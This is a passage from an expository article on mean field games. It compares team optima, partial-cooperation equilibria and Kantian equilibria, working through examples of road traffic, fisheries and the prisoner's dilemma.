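Convexity is much rarer when one member's actions affect another's state and the members have different information. A member's action then changes the state and can also signal to others what that member knows.

### Names from a hat

Without convexity, a finite team can still treat its members alike if their choices don't have to be independent. Each day it can pick N/2 drivers at random to take road B, instead of assigning the same half every time. Each driver then has the same chance of taking B, and the split is always even.

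Such a policy is exchangeable, meaning that the joint probabilities stay the same when any players swap places. Sanjari and colleagues prove that a finite team always has an exchangeable optimal policy if its states and actions lie in closed and bounded sets and its costs and dynamics are continuous. They construct one by taking any optimal policy and shuffling the roles at random. The cost does not depend on who has which role, so every shuffle is as good as the original, and so is their average.

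An exchangeable policy does not by itself reduce the problem to one representative player, because the players' choices can depend on each other. When names are drawn from a hat, drawing one driver makes the others less likely to be drawn. With N drivers, the correlation between two drivers' choices is −1/(N − 1), which is −1 for two drivers and about −0.01 for a hundred. As N grows, the choices of any fixed group of drivers become close to independent coin tosses.

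By de Finetti's theorem, players in an infinite population under any exchangeable policy behave as if they first observed a common random signal and then all randomised independently with the same probabilities. The signal can affect their choices, as when everybody chooses messaging app A or B according to one public coin toss. But a team can do at least as well without it, because the expected cost with the signal is an average over the signal's possible values. At least one value gives an expected cost no higher than that average, and the team can always act as if it had seen that value.

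Sanjari and colleagues extend this reasoning from finite teams to an infinite one. They take an exchangeable optimal policy for each N, show that a subsequence converges, and prove that the limit is optimal for the infinite team. They conclude that the infinite team can achieve its optimum with everybody using the same policy and randomising independently. So the team does no worse under the mean field control assumption that everybody uses the same policy, and any solution of the one-player control problem is optimal for the infinite team.

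They also prove that if a team of N players uses this policy, its average cost exceeds the lowest possible by at most some ε_N, which goes to zero as N grows. The theorem gives no rate. Part of the error comes from the randomness of independent choices, and Sanjari and colleagues expect this part to be typically of order 1/√N under suitable smoothness conditions. The rest comes from replacing an exchangeable policy with an independent one, and they leave its size to future work. In the two-road team, the whole error is 1/(4N).

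Sanjari and Yüksel had earlier shown that, for static teams with symmetric members and convex costs, optimal policies for N members converge to an optimal policy for the infinite team under further technical conditions. The members of these teams share no information about the population. The later work doesn't require convexity.

### When the cost jumps

Continuity matters for teams too. In one version of the two-road game, A always costs 1, while B costs 0 if at most half the drivers use it and 2 otherwise. The social optimum of the infinite population is x = 1/2, with an average cost of 1/2. If each of N drivers chooses a road by tossing a coin, slightly too many end up on B about half the time, and the average cost is then about 1.5. The expected cost is therefore about 1, twice the optimum, even as N grows.

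In this case, drivers can avoid the problem by taking B with probability slightly below one half. If 10,000 drivers each take B with probability 0.48, the share on B almost never exceeds one half, and the average cost is about 0.52. A common policy can still do well, but it differs from the one that solves the problem with infinitely many drivers.

### What the team members need to know

The theorems also differ in what players may observe. Sanjari and colleagues compare two arrangements in their discrete-time model:

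- Under centralised information, everybody knows the states and past actions of all players.
- Under mean field sharing, each player knows only her own history and how the population has been distributed across states.

The near-optimal policy needs only mean field sharing, but it performs almost as well as the best policy with centralised information. In a large team, members who know how many players are in each state therefore gain almost nothing from also knowing which players those are.

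This result also rules out any team version of the punishment example. Centralised policies include rules that respond to a single player's deviation. Such rules changed the outcome in the prisoner's dilemma by changing each player's incentives, but team members already want to minimise the common cost, so threats do not help them. The best average cost of the finite teams therefore converges, even though the costs of finite Nash equilibria may not.

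In an infinite population without common noise, the members do not even need to observe the distribution, because they can compute its path in advance. Sanjari and colleagues study a continuous-time model in which each member observes only her own state. They again find an optimal policy for the infinite team that is the same for everybody, and show that it is approximately optimal for large finite teams.

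### Two different guarantees

Both approximations justify using a policy from the infinite-population problem when the population is large but finite, but they guarantee different things. With a mean field equilibrium, no player can gain much by deviating alone, but this is of little use in judging how well a team does. With a social optimum, no other list of policies has a much lower average cost, even one that gives every player a different policy.

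Neither guarantee implies the other. In the original two-road game, a hundred selfish drivers could use either solution:

| Policy for everybody | Most that one driver can save by deviating alone | Average trip above the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium: always take B | 0 | 15 minutes |
| Social optimum: take B with probability 1/2 | 14.85 minutes | 9 seconds |

Making the population larger does not bring the rows together. Of these numbers, only the 9 seconds shrink as N grows.

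The guarantee for the social optimum also covers only the average. If a planner sent one driver in a million on a ten-hour detour, the average trip would take only about 0.04 seconds longer, so the policy would still count as nearly optimal.

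## What is the solution when only some players cooperate?

In a Nash equilibrium, one player may change policy and her own cost counts, whereas at a social optimum everybody may change at once and the average cost counts. Many real populations fit neither case. Some drivers follow a city's routing advice while others ignore it, and rival delivery companies each coordinate their own vans but not each other's. Researchers have defined several solution concepts for such populations:

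| Concept | Who may change policy | Cost that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean field Nash equilibrium | one player | her own |
| p-partial equilibrium | one selfish player, while the cooperators keep a fixed policy | her own |
| Mixed-population equilibrium | one selfish player, or all cooperators together | her own, or the cooperators' average |
| Mixed-individual equilibrium | one player | her own, worked out partly as if everybody copied her |
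| Equilibrium of a mean field type game | one whole team out of a few | the team's average |
| Equilibrium of a mean field control game | one whole team out of infinitely many | the team's average |
| Social optimum | everybody together | everybody's average |

### Cooperators who keep to the original plan

Carmona and colleagues start with a population that follows the socially optimal policy π* and let a share p of it turn selfish. The others keep using π*, although π* was optimal only for a population in which everybody used it. In a p-partial equilibrium, the selfish players use a policy π̂ with

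J(π̂; μ̂) ≤ J(π; μ̂) for every policy π,

where μ̂ combines the distributions of the selfish players and the cooperators in the proportions p and 1 − p. This is an ordinary mean field game among the selfish players, with the cooperators as a fixed part of their surroundings.

In the two-road game, half of the cooperators take road B. The selfish drivers all take B, because it is faster than A as long as anybody uses A. Traffic on B is therefore

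x = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

A selfish driver pays (1 + p)/2. A cooperator pays 1 on road A or (1 + p)/2 on road B, so cooperators pay (3 + p)/4 on average.

| Selfish share p | Selfish driver | Cooperator, on average | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one deviator) | 30 min | 45 min | 45 min |
| 10% | 33 min | 46.5 min | 45.2 min |
| 25% | 37.5 min | 48.8 min | 45.9 min |
| 50% | 45 min | 52.5 min | 48.8 min |
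| 75% | 52.5 min | 56.3 min | 53.4 min |

The 15-minute gap in the top row is the price of instability, and it shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. Selfish drivers always do better than the cooperators around them, but they do better than the 45 minutes of full cooperation only while they make up less than half of the population. Above half, they too would be better off if everybody cooperated.

Carmona and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in a much wider class of games. Ĵ(p) is the cost of a selfish player when a share p of players is selfish, and J* is the cost when everybody cooperates. A lone deviator could always keep using π*, so Ĵ(0) ≤ J*. When everybody is selfish, the game is the ordinary one, so Ĵ(1) ≥ J*. If Ĵ(p) is continuous, it must therefore equal J* at some share, and p* is the smallest such share. If a lone deviator gains anything, selfish players free-ride at every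 p below p*.

Continuity is the part that needs an assumption. Carmona and colleagues derive it from Lasry–Lions monotonicity, in their model of players who choose their velocity and pay half its square. Monotonicity also gives exactly one p-partial equilibrium for each p. The theorem does not establish that Ĵ(p) rises steadily, or that selfish players are worse off at every share above p*. Under a separate assumption, that costs are concave in the distribution, they show that

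Ĵ(p) ≥ (1 − p)·Ĵ(0) + p·J*,

so no selfish player does better than one who is alone in being selfish.

In one example, players start at the same point on a line and move over time. Each player's cost is ½X² + ½α² per unit of time, where X is her position and α is her velocity, plus a final cost of half the squared distance between her position and q times the average position. With q = −1, everybody wants to end up on the opposite side of zero from the average, and the game is monotone. If it lasts one unit of time, the threshold p* is about 40%.

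Without monotonicity, Carmona and colleagues still prove existence of an equilibrium for every p, but uniqueness only for small p. For example, in the game with two messaging apps, the planner puts everybody on the better app, A. If 60% of users turn selfish, the other 40% keep A more attractive, so nobody leaves. If 70% turn selfish, there is a second equilibrium in which the selfish users all use B and receive 0.7, while the cooperators stay on A and receive 0.6.

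The selfish players don't have to know p. Carmona and colleagues also study players who repeatedly adjust to what the population has been doing, and prove that their behaviour converges to the p-partial equilibrium. In the two-road example, it converges in one step, because road B is the better choice at every p below 1.

### Cooperators who respond

Cooperators who notice that others are selfish may want a new plan. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, let them choose one. Their mixed-population equilibrium consists of a policy for each group and satisfies three conditions:

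1. The selfish policy is a best response to the distributions of both groups.
2. The distribution of the selfish players is the one that their policy produces.
3. The cooperative policy minimises the cooperators' average cost, given the distribution of the selfish players. The cooperators' own distribution moves with their policy.

The cooperators treat the selfish players' behaviour as given, so they adapt to it but do not try to steer it. They also change policy together, because every policy would be person-by-person optimal if they could only change one at a time.

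Suppose that a quarter of the drivers are selfish and take road B, and that the cooperators send a share b of their own group there. Traffic on B is then x = 1/4 + (3/4)·b. The best b depends on whose cost the cooperators count:

- If they count their own group's average cost, they minimise 1 − b + b·x. Its derivative is −3/4 + (3/2)·b, so b = 1/2.
- If they count everybody's average cost, they want x = 1/2, so b = 1/3.

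| Cost that the cooperators count | Traffic on B | Selfish driver | Cooperator, on average | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own group's | 62.5% | 37.5 min | 48.8 min | 45.9 min |
| Everybody's | 50% | 30 min | 50 min | 45 min |

Cooperators who consider only their own group's travel time ignore the delay they cause for selfish drivers. If they consider everybody's travel time instead, they restore the best overall split, but each cooperator loses 1.25 minutes while each selfish driver saves 7.5. Selfish drivers also do better than they would under full cooperation until they make up three quarters of the population, instead of half.

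Dayanıklı and Laurière use the group's own cost. In the two-road example, this happens to give the same result as the p-partial equilibrium, because the group's average cost is 1 − (1 − p)·(b − b²), which is lowest at b = 1/2 for every p.

The two concepts differ for the flood barrier, where every resident receives 3x if a share x contributes, and contributing costs 1. In a p-partial equilibrium, where p is the selfish share, the cooperators always contribute, so x = 1 − p. If 80% of the town is selfish, each cooperator receives 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and each selfish resident receives 0.6. If the cooperators reconsider and count only their own group's payoff, they stop contributing and everybody receives 0. Each cooperator gains 0.4 by stopping, but the town's average falls from 0.4 to 0. Cooperators who count the whole town's payoff would keep contributing.

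In *Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control Problems*, Fujii (2019) earlier studied populations in which every player is selfish, populations that each cooperate internally, and combinations of the two. For each case, Fujii gives conditions under which an equilibrium exists and is an approximate equilibrium of the game with finitely many players. The approximation result requires stricter assumptions when some groups cooperate, because a group that changes its common policy still affects the other players as the population grows, while a single selfish player's influence fades. Dayanıklı and Laurière prove a similar theorem for large enough groups, in which no selfish player can gain more than a small amount alone and the cooperators cannot improve their average outcome by more than a small amount together.

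### Everybody partly cooperative

People may also be partly selfish and partly cooperative. In the mixed-individual model of Dayanıklı and Laurière, each player's cost depends on both the population's distribution, which she cannot change, and the distribution of her own state, which changes with her policy. In equilibrium, her policy minimises this cost with the population's distribution held fixed, and the two distributions coincide when everybody uses that policy.

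This generalises the λ-interpolated games, in which a player minimises a weighted average of the selfish and cooperative costs. In the newer model, the two distributions can enter the cost in any way, and they can affect how states change as well. (Dayanıklı and Laurière use λ for the degree of selfishness, the reverse of its meaning in the interpolated games. Here a stands for the degree of altruism, so a = 0 is the ordinary game and a = 1 the cooperative problem.)

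Finding a best response is harder than in an ordinary mean field game because it requires solving a mean field control problem. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2024), in *How can the tragedy of the commons be prevented?*, began with linear-quadratic versions of both mixed models. They proved that the mixed-individual version has a unique equilibrium, but for the mixed-population version they proved only that an equilibrium exists.

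### A fishery

The tragedy of the commons motivates both models. Garrett Hardin used this name in 1968 for situations in which people ruin a shared resource by each following their own interest. An ordinary mean field game of fishing predicts this outcome because no single fisher affects the stock of fish. But the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many communities avoid it through local rules and mutual restraint. Dayanıklı and Laurière asked whether partial cooperation could explain her finding.

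In their 2025 model, each fisher has a fishing effort X, which she adjusts at a rate α. The stock K, measured as a fraction of its unfished level, changes according to

dK/dt = 0.75·K·(1 − K) − K·X̄,

where X̄ is the average effort. The first term is natural growth and the second is the catch. A fisher catches K·X and sells it at a price of 2 − K·X̄, which falls as the total catch rises. She also pays 0.5·X + 0.05·X² for her effort and 0.5·α² for changing it. The stock starts at 0.7 and the average effort at 1, so the fishers initially catch 0.7 per unit of time while only about 0.16 grows back. The game lasts 4 units of time.

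A selfish fisher treats both the stock and the price as given. A fully cooperative fisher takes into account that if everybody fishes more, there will be fewer fish later and each will sell for less. A partly altruistic fisher replaces X̄ with (1 − a) times the population's average effort plus a times her own expected effort, in both the stock equation and the price.

Following guidance from the World Wildlife Fund, Dayanıklı and Laurière treat a stock below 0.3 as a cause for concern. When everybody is selfish, the stock falls below that level. When everybody cooperates, it stays around 0.5. They then compared two ways of being in between:

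| Degree or share of selfishness | Everybody selfish to this degree | This share of fishers fully selfish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays above 0.3 | stays above 0.3 |
| 30% | stays above 0.3 | stays above 0.3 |
| 50% | stays above 0.3 | falls below 0.3 |
| 70% | stays above 0.3 | falls below 0.3 |
| 100% | falls below 0.3 | falls below 0.3 |

If every fisher is 30% altruistic, the fish stock is protected, but if only half the fishers cooperate fully, it is not, because the selfish fishers free ride. When 30% of fishers are selfish, for example, they increase their effort, and the cooperators cut theirs further to protect the stock. Dayanıklı and Laurière conclude that it is better for everybody to be partly altruistic than for some people to be fully altruistic and the rest selfish.

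That conclusion depends on their definition of a cooperator, as the two-road game shows. Compare a population in which everybody has altruism a with one in which a share a cooperates fully. With partial altruism, the share on road B is 1/(1 + a), as in the interpolated games. The average trips are:

| a | Everybody partly altruistic | Share a cooperates, counting its own group's cost | Share a cooperates, counting everybody's cost |
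|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50.4 min | 53.4 min | 48.8 min |
| 50% | 46.7 min | 48.8 min | 45.0 min |
| 75% | 45.3 min | 45.9 min | 45.0 min |

Partial altruism does better than a cooperative group that considers only its own members' costs, as in the fishery, but for every a between 0 and 1 it does worse than a group that considers everyone's costs. Free riding is just as common with the second kind of group, but it raises the average cost less because the cooperators compensate for it by accepting higher costs themselves.

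The fishery results come from one set of parameters, which Dayanıklı and Laurière did not fit to data, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for any real fishery. Only the fishers' profits count in the model, so cooperators fish less partly because a smaller catch sells at a higher price, as in a cartel. Fish left in the sea at the end are worth nothing, so cooperators have no reason to protect the stock beyond the final time. The simulations show that altruism could prevent depletion, but the communities that Ostrom studied also governed themselves locally, and the model contains no rules or sanctions.

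### Teams against teams

In the mixed-population model, only one group cooperates. If the population consists of several groups that each cooperate internally and compete with one another, the model is a mean field type game. Laurière describes it as a combination of the two standard problems: each group solves a mean field control problem, and the groups look for a Nash equilibrium among themselves. With m teams, the policies (π̂_1, …, π̂_m) are an equilibrium if, for every team i and every policy π_i that the whole team could adopt,

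J_i(π̂_i, π̂_−i) ≤ J_i(π_i, π̂_−i),

where J_i is the average cost of team i's members. This looks like the definition for N players, with a team in place of each player.

The Nash test is informative again, because a team makes up a positive share of the population however many members it has. Suppose two companies each control half of the vans on the two roads. If all the vans take road B, each company's average trip is an hour. If one company moves half of its vans to road A, traffic on B falls to 75% and that company's average trip falls to 52.5 minutes. The company saves 7.5 minutes per trip on average, whether it has a hundred vans or a million.

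With m equal companies, each sends a share b of its vans along road B. In equilibrium, the time of a trip on B, x, plus the delay that the trip causes for the company's own vans, b/m, equals road A's travel time of 1, so x + b/m = 1. All companies choose the same b, so x = b = m/(m + 1).

| Number of companies | Share on B | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45.0 min |
| 2 | 67% | 46.7 min |
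| 3 | 75% | 48.8 min |
| 10 | 91% | 55.0 min |
| infinitely many | 100% | 60.0 min |

A single company reaches the social optimum, and splitting it into more and more companies brings back the selfish outcome step by step. The concept assumes that companies control their drivers. With two companies, a driver on A would save 20 minutes by switching to B but can't, because only whole companies can deviate.

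Teams can still get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Suppose three equally large companies each choose a messaging app for their staff, and all use B, which gives each user a payoff of 1. If one company switches to A, where the payoff is twice the share of all users on A, its staff get only 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 each. A company with more than half of all users would switch, since its staff would each get more than 1.

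### Why a team may need to toss a single coin

A single team with a very large population gains nothing from a common random signal, but competing teams may need one. Suppose a team of smugglers and a team of guards each divide their members between two mountain passes, with a share s of the smugglers and a share g of the guards at the first pass. The smugglers receive (s − g)² and the guards lose the same amount, so the guards want to match the smugglers' split, while the smugglers want their split to differ from the guards' as much as possible.

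If each smuggler tosses her own coin, s is almost exactly 1/2 in a large team, so the guards can match it and the smugglers receive nothing. More generally, independent coin tosses always make s predictable. But if the smugglers toss one coin and all go to the same pass, the guards do best by splitting evenly, and the smugglers receive 1/4 whichever way the coin lands. This is an equilibrium, since neither team can improve on it.

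In *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games*, Lambrecht and Laurière (2025) let each team's planner pick the team's policy at random, and each member then draws her own action from that policy. Some shocks may hit all teams and others only one. They prove that a Nash equilibrium exists in games with an infinite horizon and discounted costs, under assumptions that include closed and bounded sets of states and actions. The equilibrium policies depend on the member's state, on how each team's members are distributed across states, and on the planner's random draw, but not on the date.

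Lambrecht and Laurière's proof turns the game into one between the m planners. The state of the new game is the list of the teams' distributions, and a planner's action is a rule for her whole team. They show that solving this game is equivalent to solving the original one, then apply an existence theorem for games with a small number of players and infinitely many states. They do not prove that the solution is an approximate equilibrium for large finite teams.

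### Team-Nash equilibrium

Subramanian, Kumar and Mahajan (2023), in *Mean-field games among teams*, illustrate the difference between deviations by players and by teams with a small example, in payoffs. Two partners play against an opponent. The first partner chooses T or B, the second chooses L or R, and the opponent chooses I or II. All combinations pay 0 except these four:

| Choices | Each partner receives | Opponent receives | Can the partners gain together? |
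|---|---|---|---|
| T, L, I | 3 | 1 | no |
| B, R, I | 1 | 3 | yes, by moving to T, L |
| B, L, II | 2 | 2 | no |
| T, R, II | 1 | 5 | yes, by moving to B, L |

All four are Nash equilibria, since any change by one player alone leads to 0. Only two are also team-Nash equilibria, in which no team can do better by changing its members' strategies together.

When the partners know the same things, we can treat them as a single player who chooses a pair of actions. This doesn't work when members have private information, such as their own state, because no member can base her action on what only another member knows. Tang and colleagues developed one solution, for teams of any kind, that uses the information everybody shares. Subramanian and colleagues adapt it to large teams whose members each know their own state and how every team's members have been distributed across states.

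One approach gives each team an imaginary coordinator who sees only the teams' distributions. She chooses a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every state a member might be in, and the members apply the rule to their own states. The coordinators all have the same information, so one can solve their game backwards from the last step. With the other coordinators' rules fixed, each coordinator faces the planner's problem for a single population, except that the state is the list of all the teams' distributions.

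An equilibrium of this game in which every rule depends only on the current distributions is a mean field Markov perfect equilibrium. Subramanian and colleagues prove that it is always a team-Nash equilibrium of the original game. The converse is not true, because the rules in a Markov perfect equilibrium must also be optimal from distributions that the teams never reach, which excludes empty threats. For example, a bus company might keep a rival out of a city by threatening to run many more buses. If carrying out the threat would hurt the company once the rival had arrived, the threat can support a team-Nash equilibrium but not a Markov perfect one.

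They also prove that an equilibrium of this kind for infinitely large teams is an approximate equilibrium for large finite teams, and they give a bound on the error. Their model requires all members of a team to use the same policy and to randomise independently. They acknowledge that a team may do worse under this restriction, but defend it as simpler, more robust and fairer. The restriction also rules out the smugglers' single coin toss, unless the modeller adds a common random signal to every member's state.

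### Infinitely many large teams

If both the number of teams and the number of members in each go to infinity, the result is a mean field control game. Each team solves a mean field control problem while taking the distribution of all the other teams as fixed. Members still influence one another within their team, but no single team influences the population as a whole.

On the two roads, cooperation within such a team achieves nothing. Only total traffic matters, one company is a negligible part of it, and so every company sends all its vans along B. Cooperation within a team matters only if the members also affect each other directly. Suppose that each company has its own loading dock at the end of road B, and that a trip on B costs ½x + ½b, where x is total traffic and b is the share of the company's own vans on B. A company then minimises

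1 − b + b·(½x + ½b).

In equilibrium x = b = 2/3. Each company avoids crowding its own dock but ignores the delay it causes for other companies on the road. If all the companies cooperated, they would choose 1/2.

Drivers with altruism a = 1/2 in the mixed-individual model also choose a share of 2/3. Laurière points out that the two models are closely related. In this example their equations are identical, but their interpretations differ. In a mean field control game, the second distribution describes the other members of the team. In the mixed-individual model, it describes only the probabilities of one player's own states and actions, and she gives it weight because she is partly altruistic.

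## Can individuals reach the cooperative outcome by their own reasoning?

The economist Roemer (2019), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, suggests that people could reach a social optimum without a planner if they chose their policies differently. A Nash player chooses the policy that is best for her given what the others do. A selfish driver who finds half the traffic on road B will therefore take road B, which is why a social optimum seems to need a planner, or at least an agreement. Roemer's player instead chooses the policy she would like everybody to use. Roemer calls such players Kantian because the idea resembles Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will to become universal laws, though he claims no deeper basis in Kant's philosophy.

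### Simple Kantian equilibrium

In a symmetric game, where all players face the same problem, a policy π* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if

J(π*; μ^π*) ≤ J(π; μ^π) for every policy π.

This is the condition for a social optimum when the whole population has to use one policy. A planner interprets J(π; μ^π) as the population's average cost, while a Kantian player interprets it as her own expected cost if everyone uses π. In a symmetric game these are equal, so a Kantian player solves the planner's problem even if she cares only about herself.

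In the two-road game, she minimises (1 − p) + p² by taking road B with probability 1/2. This probability is the same for any finite number of drivers above one, as it was for the team that tossed coins.

Roemer points out that in a symmetric game the same outcome is also a Nash equilibrium among complete altruists, who each maximise everybody's total payoff. It is therefore hard to tell Kantians from altruists by their behaviour. In an infinite population, though, every policy is a Nash equilibrium for drivers who care about the average trip. The Kantian question still has a definite answer, because it compares the outcomes when everybody changes policy together.

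When players can be in different states, they may prefer different policies once they know their own state. In the epidemic, an infected player would like all healthy people to distance today, since the burden falls on them and she may be healthy again tomorrow. Infected and healthy players agree on a policy only if they choose it before knowing who will be infected, or if each of them minimises the average loss over both states.

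A small group can lose a lot by being restricted to one common policy. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, discusses a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter in which each of 20 people may send in their name. Somebody wins a prize only if exactly one name arrives, so nobody wins if they all send their names or none of them do. The best common policy is to send one's name with probability 1/20, which produces a winner 38% of the time. If an organiser instead chose one person at random to send their name, there would always be a winner.

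There may also be several best answers. If ten people win a prize for all naming the same one of three fruits, each fruit gives a simple Kantian equilibrium in which everyone names it. If they each pick a fruit at random, they all match once in 19,683 attempts on average. And the best answer may be hard to find. Istrate proves that even with two players, deciding whether some common randomised policy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

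### Rescaling everybody's action

If players differ, they will usually disagree about what everybody should do. A strong fisher would like everybody to fish longer than a weak one would. Roemer therefore has each player consider only proportional changes to what people are already doing. A fisher who would like to fish 5% longer asks whether she would be happy if everybody fished 5% longer. A list of positive efforts (E_1, …, E_N) is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if

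J_i(E_1, …, E_N) ≤ J_i(r·E_1, …, r·E_N) for every player i and every r ≥ 0.

For example, suppose two fishers spend E_1 and E_2 hours on a lake, and each hour yields 12 − E_1 − E_2 fish. The effort is as bad for the first fisher as losing E_1² fish, and for the second, who is stronger, as losing ½E_2² fish. If everybody's hours are multiplied by r, starting from E_1 = 1.5 and E_2 = 3, the first fisher is left with the equivalent of 18r − 9r² fish and the second with 36r − 18r². Both are highest at r = 1, so neither fisher wants everybody's hours to be rescaled.

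| | Hours fished | Net payoffs, in fish |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 2.2 and 3.3 | 9.5 and 16.1 |
| Multiplicative Kantian equilibrium | 1.5 and 3 | 9 and 18 |

The Kantian outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes one fisher better off without making the other worse off. Roemer proves this for any fishing economy of this kind in which everybody fishes a positive amount. Rescaling all efforts by the same factor leaves each fisher's share of the catch unchanged, so she compares her own effort with what extra effort adds to the total catch, as efficiency requires. But the first fisher is worse off than in the Nash equilibrium. In *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, Kordonis (2018) doubts that a badly disadvantaged player would cooperate on such terms when she could do better by acting alone.

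The rescaling rule also has to suit the sharing rule. If hunters divide the catch equally, the multiplicative question doesn't lead to an efficient outcome. Roemer shows that an additive question does. A hunter who wants a two-hour nap asks how she would like it if everybody took one. He thinks the simple Kantian question is natural and that many people ask it, but he doesn't claim this about the multiplicative and additive versions, which he offers mainly as advice to communities.

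Another difficulty is that the answer depends on which road's probability drivers rescale. On the two roads, p = 1/2 passes the multiplicative test, but so does p = 0, because zero times anything is zero. If drivers rescale the probability of taking road A instead, p = 1 passes, which is the wasteful Nash equilibrium.

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, use this dependence to protect Kantians from free riders. Let two people contribute x_1 and x_2 to a common fund, and let each receive x_1 + x_2 − ½x_i². A selfish person contributes 1 whatever the other does. Two Kantians contribute 2 each and receive 2. When a Kantian meets a selfish person, the result depends on what she rescales:

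- If she rescales whole contributions, she gives 1.62 and receives 1.31, while the selfish person receives 2.12.
- If she rescales only what people give above the selfish level of 1, the selfish person's excess is zero and stays zero. The Kantian can then do no better than to give 1 as well, and both receive 1.5.

When two people meet and can recognise each other's type, a Kantian who follows the second rule never does worse than a selfish person would in her place, assuming that two Kantians settle on the better of their two equilibria. In *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026), Sloev and Lianos prove that any interior Pareto-efficient outcome can be made a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium by choosing suitable starting points. People who adopt the multiplicative rule therefore still have to agree on a starting point, which largely means agreeing on who gets what.

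### Kordonis's imagined groups

Kordonis works with a continuum of players, as in a mean field game, and lets them be Kantian to a degree. Each player imagines that she belongs to a group whose members all use the same strategy. She chooses the strategy that minimises the group's average cost, assuming that everyone outside the group keeps their current strategy. The group is imaginary, and she may include someone whose own imagined group doesn't include her.

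For identical players whose costs depend on their own action u and the population's average action ū, the model is short. If a player's group makes up a share α of the population, she chooses u to minimise

J(u; α·u + (1 − α)·ū)

with ū held fixed. In equilibrium, u = ū. Kordonis calls this an r-Kant-Nash equilibrium, where r describes the group.

If α = 0, the group is only the player herself. She minimises J(u; ū), which leads to a mean field Nash equilibrium. If α = 1, the group is the whole population, and she minimises J(u; u), as a planner would. When players have different types, a strategy gives an action for each type, so players can follow the same strategy without all taking the same action. In that case, a player with α = 1 minimises the population's average cost, as if she didn't know which type she would be.

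In the fishing example of Kordonis, a fisher with effort u has the cost

J(u; ū) = u² − (1 − ū)·u.

The first term is the cost of her effort and the second is her revenue, which falls as the others fish more. With a group of size α, she minimises

u² − (1 − α·u − (1 − α)·ū)·u.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2u − 1 + 2αu + (1 − α)ū = 0. With u = ū, this becomes (3 + α)·u = 1, so

u = 1/(3 + α).

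| Size of the imagined group, α | Effort | Profit per fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash equilibrium) | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.25 | 0.308 | 0.118 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.122 |
| 1 (full cooperation) | 0.250 | 0.125 |

If every fisher imagines that half the population moves with her, they secure about 82% of the possible gain. In the two-road game, the share on road B is 1/(1 + α), the same formula as in the λ-interpolated games.

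Kordonis compares Kantian cooperation with altruism. An altruistic fisher weights her own cost by 1 − α/2 and the total cost of the others by α/2, and her equilibrium effort is (2 − α)/(6 − 2α). At α = 0.5 this is 0.3, which gives a profit of 0.120, slightly less than the Kantian fishers earn. Kordonis concludes that Kantian cooperation is more effective. That is true for every α strictly between 0 and 1, but α is a share of the population in the Kantian model and sets the weight on other people's costs in the altruistic one, so there is no particular reason to compare the two at equal values of α.

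### The charge of magical thinking

One objection to Kantian reasoning is that a player's choice doesn't make anybody else choose the same. If all the fishers use an effort of 1/4, one who raises hers to 3/8 earns 0.141 instead of 0.125, and her effect on the stock of fish is negligible. Under the Kantian calculation she would lose, because it includes extra fishing by the others that will not happen.

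The philosopher Jon Elster calls this magical thinking. As Istrate quotes him, people act as if they had "a causal influence on outcomes that are effectively outside their control". The objection is especially hard to avoid in a mean field game, where a player's influence on the population is exactly zero. Everybody would be better off if everybody reasoned this way, but according to the objection, that doesn't give any individual a reason to do so.

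Roemer replies that Kantian players need not have a false belief. They think it is right to take the action they would like everybody to take, and they know that others decide for themselves. He gives recycling as an example. In many cities nobody checks whether people recycle, and one household's effort makes no noticeable difference to the environment, yet many people do it.

This reply has to assume that people hold such a moral rule and trust one another to follow it. Roemer concedes that in a game played only once, with no past experience to build trust on, the Nash equilibrium is the rational solution. He also expects many people to cooperate only if enough others do, which can make cooperation fragile. Suppose ten workers are on strike. The first strikes whatever happens, the second needs to see one other striker, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. A strike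 by all ten is stable. But if the first worker is replaced by one who always crosses the picket line, the tenth sees only eight others striking and goes back to work, then the ninth does, and so on until nobody is striking.

Another reply is team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and others developed. The player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", works out which combination of actions would be best for the group, and does her part. This doesn't require magical thinking, because the group's actions together cause the outcome. The combination doesn't have to be symmetric. A team of two drivers can decide that one takes each road, whereas simple Kantian players have to toss coins. Istrate shows that Kantian equilibria, suitably defined, are a proper subset of team-reasoning equilibria.

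Team reasoning must assume that players identify with the group, agree on its goal, and expect the other members to reason as a team too. It also doesn't explain why a driver should think of herself as part of "we" when she could save 15 minutes by thinking of herself as "I". This question is most of the problem for drivers who keep their own costs, though it doesn't arise for a team with a common cost, because no member has anything to gain by leaving.

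The third reply is that the choices are not independent, even though one doesn't cause the others. Under what Hofstadter called superrationality, if reasoning leads me to cooperate, it will also lead anyone who reasons as I do to cooperate. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) notes that functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats a prisoner's dilemma between twins in the same way. Because my twin and I follow the same reasoning, the outcomes in which only one of us confesses are not really available.

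Whether a player should cooperate depends on how similar the other players' reasoning is to her own. Suppose two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and three each if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets five years. If the other prisoner makes the same choice as I do with probability c, whichever I choose, I expect 5 − 4c years if I stay silent and 3c if I confess. Silence is better only if c is above 5/7, or about 71%. For the flood barrier, where each resident receives 3x and a contribution costs 1, a resident should contribute if more than a third of the town will decide as she does. On this reading, α in Kordonis's model would be the share of the population whose reasoning actually matches the player's own, not the size of a group she imagines.

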